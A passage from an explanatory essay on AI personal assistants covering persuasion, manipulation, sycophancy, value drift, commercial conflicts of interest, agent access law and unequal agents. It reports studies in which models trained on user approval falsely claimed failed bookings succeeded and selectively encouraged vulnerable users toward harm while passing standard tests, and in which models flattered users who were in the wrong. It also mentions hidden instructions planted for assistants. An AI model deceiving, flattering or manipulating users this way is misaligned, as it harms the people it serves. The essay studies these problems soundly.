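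Earlier evidence was less one-sided. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined previous studies and found too little evidence to say that models and humans differed overall in persuasiveness. It also recommended testing again as models improved, and Hackenburg and colleagues did so. However, their participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, whereas a personal assistant would talk to its user every day and know far more about them.

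The evidence is mixed on whether knowing more about a user makes an assistant more persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared generic charity appeals with personalised ones. The personalised appeals raised more money in its second study but not in its first. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so an assistant with mistaken notes about its user might be less persuasive than one with none. Earlier experiments that tailored messages to people's demographic traits also had conflicting results. A personal assistant that had read a year of its user's email would know much more than their age and sex, so these results are a weak guide to how persuasive it could be.

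### How training on approval can change the user

An assistant can learn to influence people without anyone intending it. Developers can ask users to mark answers with a thumbs up or down, then train the model to produce more answers like the ones users approved. But approval depends on the user's state of mind as well as on the answer, so a model can gain approval by giving better answers or by making its users easier to please. The ratings don't distinguish between these, so training reinforces either one if it raises approval.

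*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her satisfaction may learn that reassuring her about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. Suppose encouragement scores 6 points for satisfaction every week. Reassurance scores only 2 in the first week, because Alice still cares about her diet, but 8 a week once she has stopped worrying.

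| Weeks counted | Total approval for encouragement | Total approval for reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 |
| 10 | 60 | 74 |

Training that counts four weeks or more will favour reassurance. In general, such a system maximises

*R*θ₁(*a*₁) + *R*θ₂(*a*₂) + … + *R*θₙ(*a*ₙ)

Here *a* is what the assistant does at each step, θ is the user's state of mind at that step, and *R* is how much a user in that state approves. The assistant's actions affect later values of θ, so changing the user is one way to increase total approval. Carroll and colleagues consider a simplified case in which the user has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will always change the user if the changed user would give higher approval on average than the unchanged user ever could.

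Counting only one week would protect Alice, but a short horizon can cause other problems. For example, a recommender system optimised only for the next click will favour misleading headlines, because the later loss of trust isn't counted.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn this kind of behaviour. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket but the booking system failed. The users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and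 the chatbot learned to encourage them.

The chatbot learned to do this even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded it, and it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It could pick out the vulnerable users because their background information implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Such selective behaviour is hard to catch, because a tester who checked 20 randomly chosen users would have only a one-in-three chance of including a vulnerable one. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training did little to stop the behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

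These users were simulated, the model is now old, and the clues about who was vulnerable were unusually clear. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce manipulation, but not how often commercial training produces it. A personal assistant's notes about its user could supply similar clues.

Sycophancy is a milder result of the same incentive, and it has been easy to find in real products. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models told 51 per cent of them that they were not at fault.

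The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic AI rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Training on their ratings would therefore favour the version that made them less willing to repair the relationship.

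The participants reported their intentions straight after the chat, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether fewer of them apologised. But if Asha and Ben fall out over the street and each assistant tells its user they behaved reasonably, both will probably be less willing to compromise at the next meeting. In the experiments, the sycophantic AI was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

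### Drift through reliance

An assistant can influence its user without arguing or flattering. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people replied to a post in a simulated online discussion. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side of the question but only suggested the next few words of their sentences. Using it still affected the writers' own views. The researchers had chosen the slant, but an assistant could also acquire one from its training data.

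People also let an assistant's words stand as their own. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to rate political proposals from 0 to 100, list their reasons and write a paragraph about each proposal. An AI model was given only the rating, the list or the paragraph, and wrote its own version of the paragraph. When asked to edit that version until it reflected their opinion, people changed it only 23 per cent of the time, and most changes were small. Even when the model was given only the rating and supplied all the reasons, people left its text alone more than 70 per cent of the time. They may have agreed with those reasons or not cared enough to change them, but a council that received these paragraphs would be reading reasons that came from the model.

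In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest might wrongly come to believe the land is scrub. She might know it is a forest but feel pressured to rank jobs above wildlife. Or she might want to protect the forest but submit an AI-drafted comment that doesn't say so.

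Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about society and culture, but under 1 per cent of those about software development.

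These figures mostly measure risk. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm in far fewer conversations. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but a user whose values had shifted might not notice or mention it. Another AI model rated the conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe, and over 95 per cent of its ratings in a test set were within one level of a human's. This is a loose check, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level of three of the four possible ratings.

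Users often asked for this kind of guidance, with questions such as "what should I do" and "am I wrong". In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. This could happen if users sometimes approve of influence that is bad for them, though some people may simply want to hand over decisions. The share of risky conversations in this set also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, perhaps because different people were giving feedback.

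Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, so they could not follow anyone's values over months. The long-term effect depends on how quickly each influence fades. Suppose a weekly conversation moves a user's opinion by 1 point out of 100. If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades each week, the opinion will have moved about 10 points after a year. If half of it fades each week, the opinion will never move more than 2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

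### When is a change of mind legitimate?

Teachers, friends and good advisers also change what people want, so influence is not wrong in itself. The hard part is finding a test that allows education but excludes manipulation.

Asking users afterwards whether they are glad of the change isn't enough, because the influence may have produced their approval. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. When the system shows him one, he gives it −100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives +100 to each one after that. By the third, the system's total is positive. Bob is sincerely pleased, though his earlier self would have been appalled. But the same numbers could describe a child who hates her first violin lesson and loves the rest, so the pattern of approval isn't enough to tell a good change from a bad one.

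Relying on what people wanted beforehand has the opposite fault, because it can entrench views they would have come to question. A therapy chatbot that learns what its user approves of now and sticks to it, for example, will encourage any unhealthy ways of thinking he currently endorses. A stricter rule would allow influence only when every version of the person, before and after, prefers the result to having had no assistant. In Bob's case, the only policy this rule allows is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that it can stop the assistant from helping.

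Some wants are a poor guide even if no assistant has influenced them. The fox in the fable of the sour grapes stops wanting the grapes because he can't reach them, and he doesn't notice the change. Elster called this an adaptive preference, which differs from deliberately learning to be content with what one has. A resident who has lived beside the noisy machine for ten years may likewise have stopped wanting to sit in her garden. An assistant that learned from her behaviour would report that a quiet garden is worth little to her, and the firm would face a smaller claim because its noise had lasted so long. A better assistant might suggest that she spend an afternoon in the garden while the machine is off, and then ask her again.

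That suggestion is also an attempt to influence her, but it is easier to defend because she can judge the quiet for herself. A more promising test, then, is how the change came about. A change is more likely to be legitimate if the assistant used true information that the user could check, left her free to ignore it, and did nothing that would make her reject the change if she found out. Suggesting an afternoon in the garden passes this test, but a year of unrequested reassurance about the noise probably does not.

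The test is harder to apply to conversations like those Hackenburg and colleagues studied. The AI persuaded people by giving them information, which looks like education, but they could not tell which of its claims were false. People in that position cannot rely on their own judgement to protect them, so they depend on the assistant being accurate.

### Present self, earlier self or aspirational self

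Even an assistant that never manipulates anyone must decide what to do when its user's values appear to change. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can adopt whatever values the user now says she holds ("chase the horizon") or keep to the ones she started with ("drop anchor"). Lang imagines an adviser that has one model of who its user is and another of who she would like to be, and tries to bring the first closer to the second.

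Suppose Asha tells her assistant in January that she wants the street closed to cars and hopes to become someone who walks everywhere. In June, after three wet weeks of walking her children to school, she tells it to vote to leave the street open.

An assistant that follows her present self votes to leave it open. This respects her instruction, but if she was only tired of the rain, she may regret the vote by August. The assistant may also have helped cause the change, for instance by agreeing every morning that walking was miserable.

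If the assistant follows her earlier wishes, it votes for closure. That would be a mistake if her mother had moved in with her in May and needed lifts to hospital. Following someone's original wishes can also lead to a life they dislike. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could push him to become one, but he would then hate the life, and an assistant that still followed his original ambition would keep him in it.

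An assistant that serves the person Asha hopes to become also votes for closure, because she hopes to be someone who walks everywhere. But she may hope just as much to be a daughter who looks after her mother, and the two hopes now conflict. As Lang points out, people's aspirations can be vague, unrealistic or contradictory, and they change over time.

Lang proposes that the assistant reason with its user. In Asha's case, it would try to find out whether it had misunderstood her in January, she had changed her mind, or she still held her old values and was making an excuse. It would ask for a stronger justification if the change was large, sudden and poorly explained, and it would have to justify its own doubts in return. Lang admits that a real change of values can sound almost exactly like an excuse. For example, someone who gives up a demanding moral theory after being advised to donate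 more money may have found a flaw in the theory or may just want to keep the money.

This is sensible for an adviser but risky, because the assistant might argue better than a champion debater. When it asks Asha to defend her change of mind, it could talk her out of a sound decision while sincerely trying to test it. Reasoning together also works less well for a delegate. Lang's adviser never overrules its user, and holds her to account only by declining to revise its model of her without good reasons. But a delegate that declined to update its model on the day of the vote would cast a vote Asha had told it not to cast.

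A delegate could instead remind Asha once of what she said in January and then follow her latest instruction. It could still consider her earlier goal when giving advice. An assistant has a stronger case for holding to an earlier wish when the user asked it to in advance, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. Even then, she should be able to cancel the arrangement after a delay, in case her reasons have changed.

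### The assistant as a shield

Advocates can reply that people already face advertisers and campaigners who want to change their minds, and that a loyal assistant could protect them. It might read messages first, check their claims, point out pressure tactics and find the best argument on the other side. The experiments on persuasion suggest that people need this help, since participants could hardly tell false claims from true ones.

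Warnings alone would probably do little. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* cites a study in which telling people a message had been targeted at them did not remove its persuasive advantage.

Checking claims is more promising. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to pick out the factual claims in their persuaders' messages and check them against information on the web. An assistant could do the same for a campaign leaflet. The researchers used these checks to analyse the conversations and did not test whether seeing the results would make people harder to mislead. They cite research finding that conversations with AI can reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, which suggests that an assistant could undo some false persuasion. They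 also cite work in which AI persuaded people to adopt such theories.

An assistant might also reduce an AI campaigner's advantage by condensing and delaying incoming messages. In the experiment with coached debaters, limiting the AI to short, delayed messages cut its effect from roughly 14 points to 10. Most of the effect would remain, though, and a short summary could make a misleading argument clearer.

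Campaigners would also adapt by hiding instructions to the assistant in their messages, as the cheating businesses did in the simulated market. Some models resisted these instructions far better than others, so how well a person is protected may depend on which assistant they have.

An assistant that successfully shields its user from pressure tactics could still block too much. If Asha's assistant treated emotional appeals as pressure tactics, it might withhold a message from the neighbour whose child was nearly run over. She could ask for a list of everything it withheld, but few of Habermolt's users corrected what their agents had written, and such a list may get even less attention. The company that runs the assistant would also influence which campaigns reach her, and it may have its own advertisers.

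## What would keep an assistant loyal to its user?

The company behind Asha's assistant has to cover its computing costs. It can charge her a subscription, sell advertising, take commissions on what she buys, or do all three. Its choice affects whether it earns more by helping her or by steering her.

### Who pays for the assistant

With a subscription, the user is the customer, and the company earns more if she renews. Anthropic's Max plans cost $100 or $200 a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. That gives Anthropic good reason to keep subscribers satisfied, but people can be satisfied with an assistant that flatters them. A company that charges a flat fee also profits from using less computing power on each request, if the user doesn't notice.

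When advertising funds an assistant, the customers are firms that want to influence the user. Meta, which makes Muse, has long earned nearly all its income from advertising. Amazon recently reported almost $20 billion of advertising revenue in a single quarter, according to Digiday's *Amazon’s auction trial puts agentic advertising’s trust problem in focus*. If an assistant goes straight to the right product, its user doesn't see the advertisements. Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes a shopping assistant, has said that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. A company that funded its assistant by advertising would need another way to give advertisers influence, most obviously through the assistant's recommendations.

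Commissions create a more direct conflict. Suppose Asha pays £20 a month for her assistant, or £240 over the next year. Her provider earns no commission on the fridge that suits her best, but £20 on a slightly worse one. Recommending the worse fridge is profitable unless the chance that she will notice and cancel is more than about 8 per cent. If she instead uses a free version that earns the company £24 a year, that chance would have to exceed about 83 per cent to make the recommendation unprofitable. A subscription therefore discourages steering, but it doesn't rule it out, because a company that charges a monthly fee can also take commissions.

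The longer Asha uses the assistant, the more it learns about her and the more she loses by leaving. Even if she does notice the worse fridge, she may decide to stay.

### Can competition make biased companies serve users?

Companies with mixed motives might still serve their users well if they had to compete for them. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) work out when this would happen. In their model, each AI company knows something that users don't and cares about what users do. For example, a drug manufacturer that offers doctors a diagnostic assistant would like them to prescribe its own drugs. Each company first commits to a policy for how its assistant will talk to users. Each user then chooses an assistant, talks to it and makes a decision.

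Suppose Asha can choose between two assistants. One belongs to a company that sells warranties, so it gains when she buys a fridge that won't break down. The other belongs to a discount shop, so it gains when she buys a cheap one. She cares equally about durability and price, so her gain is the sum of theirs. Of the hundred fridges on sale, 97 are no good to anyone, and she can't tell which without advice.

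| Fridge | Warranty company gains | Discount shop gains | Asha gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mid-range | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Cheapest | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If both assistants recommend the luxury fridge, the discount shop gains nothing, but it can gain 7 by recommending the mid-range one and winning Asha over. If both recommend the cheapest, the warranty company has the same reason to switch to the mid-range one. Once both recommend the mid-range fridge, neither can attract her with anything else, so she gets the best fridge for her even though neither company wanted her to have it.

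Collina and colleagues call the general condition Weak Market Alignment. It requires each company's gain to be a sum of separate amounts, one for each user:

*P*ⱼ = λⱼ₁*F*ⱼ₁ + λⱼ₂*F*ⱼ₂ + … + λⱼₙ*F*ⱼₙ + a constant

It also requires each user's gain to be a mix of the amounts that her decision contributes to the various companies:

*U*ᵢ = *w*₁ᵢ*F*₁ᵢ + *w*₂ᵢ*F*₂ᵢ + … + *w*ₖᵢ*F*ₖᵢ + a constant

Here *F*ⱼᵢ is how much company *j* likes what user *i* does, λⱼᵢ is how much weight the company gives that user, and *w*ⱼᵢ is how much the company's preference contributes to her interests. No weight can be negative, and a company whose preference contributes to her interests must give her some weight. In the fridge example, the two middle columns are the *F*s and both *w*s are 1. Only some of the companies in a market need to satisfy the condition.

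When the condition holds and companies can treat each user differently, each user does at least as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant that knew only what all the companies satisfying the condition know. (An equilibrium is a situation in which no company would gain by changing its policy alone.) If the two equations are only approximately true, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the errors.

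The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a user is doing worse than that. Any of these companies could offer her the aligned policy, and she would take it. In equilibrium no company has a reason to make this offer, so the switch would not increase any company's *F* for her. Her gain is a weighted sum of those *F*s, with no negative weights, so the switch could not increase her gain either. This contradicts the assumption that she was doing worse.

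The theorem is limited because its comparison is with what every company knows. If only one company has discovered that the mid-range fridge leaks, the theorem does not guarantee that Asha will hear about it.

### Why one policy for everyone can fail

Personalisation matters because a company that must treat all users alike may prefer to tell them nothing. Suppose Ben and a rival shopkeeper each want to know which of 100 wholesalers is reliable. Switching to one at random would be worse than not switching. Company X gains 1 point if Ben finds the reliable wholesaler and 3 if his rival gives up. Company Y gains 1 point if the rival finds the reliable wholesaler and 3 if Ben gives up.

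If each company must use one policy for both shopkeepers, both companies can stay silent and gain 3 points each. A company that revealed the answer would help both shopkeepers and gain only 1. With separate policies, X tells Ben and Y tells his rival, so each company gains only 1 point. Both companies would have preferred silence, but neither can stop the other from speaking.

A single policy can work under the stricter condition that each company's gain is a mix of the users' gains, given some further assumptions. But one new user with unusual interests can then break the guarantee for everyone else, whereas personalised policies preserve it for existing users.

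Personalisation has this effect only when there is competition. Collina and colleagues cite earlier research in which one well-informed party that could speak privately to each listener could exploit them one by one. An assistant that knows Asha well is therefore most dangerous when she has no other assistant to use.

### A test on opinion data

Collina and colleagues tested their conditions on answers to US opinion surveys from 2017 and 2021, with demographic groups standing in for users and language models for companies. A group's gain from an answer was the share of its members who chose it, and a model's gain was the probability it assigned to it. The researchers then checked whether a weighted mix of models, with no negative weights, could reproduce each group's opinions.

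Mixes of models fitted much better than the best single model or a simple average of all the models, though each added model improved the fit by less. Among political groups, the "very conservative" were the hardest to match. Errors were roughly 30 to 40 per cent larger under the stricter condition for a single policy.

This is modest support for the theory. The theorem depends on the largest error for any question and answer, while the test measured average errors. The models were also not competing for users. Most importantly, the test compared models' opinions with people's opinions, but a company's commercial interests may have little to do with the opinions its model expresses. For example, two companies' models could express different opinions about abortion while both companies earn commissions from the same shop.

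### Do real markets fit the model?

In the theory, each user knows how every assistant would treat her and chooses the best. Real users find this much harder. People in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and a user may never learn that another assistant would have got her a better deal. If the warranty company's assistant can make the luxury fridge seem worth 15 to Asha, she will choose it over an honest recommendation worth 14.

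Even professional buyers can struggle to judge a service they use every day. The US Federal Trade Commission accuses Amazon of secretly inflating prices in its advertising auctions, with surcharges of up to 50 per cent on ordinary days. Amazon disputes this, and the case continues. Digiday points out that advertisers can see what they paid but can't establish how Amazon calculated it. A shopper who receives one recommendation has even less information with which to judge the service.

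The theory also assumes that companies keep to their policies. Collina and colleagues argue that training a new model takes so much time and money that a company is in effect committed once it has released one. This is true of the model, but a company can quickly change the instructions it gives the model or the list of sellers that pay the company. Users could choose an assistant for its honesty and find a year later that its owner had signed a deal with a retailer.

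Promises can be unclear too. In November 2026 a US judge allowed subscribers to sue Anthropic over its claim that Max plans give "5x or 20x more usage". The subscribers say people would take this to mean monthly usage, while Anthropic says it means usage per session, according to NDTV. The court has not decided who is right. Usage is far easier to measure than loyalty, so a promise to act in the user's interest would be even harder to enforce.

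Krier is more optimistic about competition. He expects switching costs to approach zero, so that users will quickly identify and abandon "parasitic" agents. He also argues that assistants have weaker network effects than social media, which is reasonable because Asha can change assistants without persuading her friends to follow. But Krier also wants an agent to build a detailed model of its user over many conversations, and a new agent would have to start again. If teaching a new one would take £60 worth of Asha's time, her current provider can cost her nearly £5 a month for a year before it is worth leaving. Krier would give users complete control of these profiles. If that includes the right to take them to a competitor, most of this switching cost disappears.

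The companies must also have different biases. Suppose a second warranty company's assistant replaces the discount shop's. Both companies now gain 10 from the luxury fridge and 7 from the mid-range one, so neither has any reason to recommend the better choice. Asha would benefit from the return of one discount shop but not from ten more warranty companies. If most assistants earn commissions from the same few retailers, a market with many brands could still give every user the same bad advice. Mistakes that models share would have a similar effect, even without any commercial motive.

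Companies might also avoid competing. In a proposed class action, AI users in California accuse the leading AI platforms of breaking antitrust law by collaborating, though this has not been proven. In November 2026 a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

Finally, in the theory a user's gain depends only on her own decision. Competition of this kind could make assistants loyal to their users, but it would do nothing about externalities.

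### Agent advocates and platform agents

In 2025 Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar distinguished "agent advocates", which answer to the user, from "platform agents", which a company controls and can use for its own purposes. A shop has reason to make its own assistant favour the products that earn the shop most, whereas an independent assistant could compare several shops.

An assistant can be an advocate in one transaction and a platform agent in another, so its independence has to be judged in relation to the parties it deals with. Meta has no obvious reason to protect Amazon's profits, so its assistant, Muse, may bargain hard for a user who shops there. But if she is choosing between two restaurants and one of them advertises on Instagram, which Meta owns, Meta has an interest in her choice.

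Kolt and Lazar are also among the researchers behind Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, who worry that websites will shut out independent agents and push users towards their own. They propose three principles:

- **Delegation.** If a user is entitled to use a service, she should normally be able to use it through an agent she has authorised.
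- **Transparency.** Websites should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and the people they act for.
- **Proportional restriction.** A website should restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and by the least restrictive means that works.

The argument for delegation is that the agent exercises the user's right and so needs none of its own. A website can't require a user to choose a particular browser, and on this view it shouldn't require her to click every button herself. One objection is that websites can stop subscribers from sharing a login with a friend. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend might otherwise have paid for a subscription, while an AI agent would not have.

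That is true of the agent, but the company that runs it may benefit from what it sees, such as which products people buy and at what price. Pattison and colleagues accept that an agent oversteps its authority if it collects training data for its maker while doing a task for its user. The case for letting agents in therefore depends partly on their loyalty to their users.

The transparency principle appears to conflict with the right to browse anonymously. Pattison and colleagues suggest that if a person could visit a site without giving her name, her agent should be able to show that someone has authorised it without revealing who.

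Under the third principle, a website could restrict agents to prevent fraud, protect other people's privacy or keep its servers running. Some website operators told the researchers that an agent answering one request can create 20 times as much traffic as a human visitor. A website could not block agents to trap users' data or protect its own agent from rivals. Lost advertising might not be a good enough reason either, since the law already allows people to use ad blockers.

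Visits from agents are harder on a local newspaper than on Amazon. A shop can still make a sale when an agent visits, but a newspaper funded by advertising may earn nothing. Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents could make small payments for what they read, though they don't claim to have a complete plan for funding the web. Until such payments are common, a newspaper has a better reason than a shop to turn agents away.

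### Amazon v. Perplexity

American courts have begun to decide who controls this access. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's Comet assistant entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had obtained (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

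On 4 August the court overturned it. Judge Smith (2026), writing for a panel of three in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal law against computer hacking, which punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but those servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, using the assistant as her tool.

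According to The Indian Express, this was the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may enter online platforms. In September the court rejected Amazon's attempt to reverse the ruling (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The August ruling concerned a temporary order, on the facts then before the court. It did not establish a right to use an agent or oblige Amazon to let agents in. It also depended on how data moved between the computers, so a court could rule differently on a version of the assistant that worked differently. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in which it relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 December, a judge dismissed parts of that complaint but allowed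 claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

Amazon also began blocking Muse in September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. It also objects that agents bypass the personalised features of its shopping pages. According to Constantin, Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent uses passwords from secure storage without being able to see them.

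Under the three principles, neither side would get everything it wants. Amazon could fairly demand that Muse identify itself. If the worry about passwords is well founded, Amazon could also insist on a safer login method, which would be less restrictive than a ban. A user's wish to skip Amazon's personalised suggestions would be a poor reason to block her agent, especially as Amazon has its own agents.

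Perplexity also chose not to have its assistant identify itself, which mattered, according to the August opinion, because Amazon could then have blocked it. Honest agents are at a disadvantage if they get blocked for identifying themselves, so a duty to identify agents will work only alongside a duty to admit them. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill on agents' access that Pattison and colleagues consider very close to their own proposals.

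### A legal duty of loyalty

Like AI assistants, lawyers and trustees know more than the people they serve and could profit from it, so the law requires them to put those people first. A lawyer can't normally act for both sides in a dispute, and a trustee can't take a secret commission. Ordinary agents, such as someone who sells a house for its owner, owe similar duties of loyalty, care and obedience.

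A duty of this kind would have to fall on the companies that run AI assistants. The appeals court treated Comet's assistant as a tool and not a person, and nobody can sue a tool. The company would be responsible for what its assistant recommends, even if no employee intended to steer anyone.

Such a duty would make some claims easier to bring. Asha might find it hard to prove that the worse fridge cost her anything, but a trustee who takes a secret commission usually has to hand it over even if nobody lost money. That alone would not stop a determined company. If only one in fifty secret commissions is discovered, a company that takes £20 each time collects £1,000 for every £20 it gives back. The total penalty for each discovered commission would have to be at least £1,000 to remove the profit.

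Audits could make disloyalty more likely to be discovered. An auditor might give the assistant the same request hundreds of times, varying only which fridge carries a commission, and see whether the assistant tends to recommend that fridge. This would catch a consistent bias that no single user could detect. It would work less well if the assistant steered only a few users, because the auditor might never think to imitate their profiles.

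The rule against acting for both sides is harder to apply to AI assistants. If Asha and the person selling her a used car have assistants from the same company, that company is working for both of them. With only a few leading providers, this would happen constantly, and forbidding it would leave many people unable to bargain through their assistants. A more practical rule would require the company to keep the two users' information apart and let outsiders check that it does.

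The law usually allows a conflict of interest if the person affected has agreed to it. Krier imagines a health insurer that offers a user a lower premium if she lets her agent discourage her from buying sugary food. Her agent would then work partly for the insurer, but she would know this and benefit from it. The same arrangement would be disloyal if she had only ticked a box to accept terms she never read, because a duty of loyalty that companies could cancel that way would protect hardly any users.

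### Law, provider and user

Like Kirk and colleagues, Krier thinks an agent should follow its user's wishes within the provider's rules, which must themselves stay within the law. But he relies more than they do on competition to constrain providers. For example, a provider may refuse to handle subjects it considers harmful to its brand, and he expects users who find this too restrictive to switch to another provider.

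Competition is a better check on refusals than on steering. If an assistant won't discuss a subject, its user sees this immediately and can try another assistant. If it recommends the second-best fridge, the answer still looks helpful to her. Krier admits that the hardest practical problem is designing an agent that is aligned with its user and producing evidence that it is. He also accepts that some cases may need more than market forces.

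The outer layer could therefore do more for the user than forbid crimes. A law could require companies to disclose who pays them for recommendations, let auditors test for bias, and let users take their profiles elsewhere. These rules would make it easier for users to find and leave a disloyal assistant, as Krier expects them to, without requiring an official to decide which fridge was best for Asha.

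Putting the law outermost also gives governments considerable power over every assistant. A lawyer can usually refuse to reveal what a client has said in confidence, even to a court. Without a similar protection, a government could order a company to hand over everything a user had told her assistant, and users who had confided the most would be the most exposed.

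## What happens when some parties have stronger assistants than others?

A loyal assistant can still be outmatched. If Asha's phone runs a small, cheap model and her landlord's agent runs an expensive one, Asha may pay more rent than she would have with a better assistant, even if both are loyal. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Inequality* that people can differ in whether they can use an agent at all, how good it is and how many they can run at once. Experiments have mostly tested differences in quality.

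### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude agents traded belongings for 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees, who later met to hand over the goods.

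The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants didn't find out which until they had completed a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, about five per person.

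The table compares the two models. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were really equal. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
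| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost its user 12 or 13 per cent on a typical item. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals averaged 4.05 when made by Opus and 4.06 when made by Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant.

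Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. That would be worrying, because users who don't notice a bad deal have no reason to switch assistants. But participants saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, and the goods differed as well as the prices, so someone might reasonably prefer the market where she got a bicycle she wanted, even if she overpaid by a few dollars. The evidence for a gap in prices is stronger than the evidence for any gap in how much people valued the outcome.

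The participants were also volunteers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, who traded spare belongings with colleagues and spent money they had been given. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. The price comparison covers only items that sold, so part of Opus's advantage may come from finding better buyers and sellers rather than from haggling. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices those users had set. Anthropic notes some tension between this result and research by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's instructions do affect how well their agents perform.

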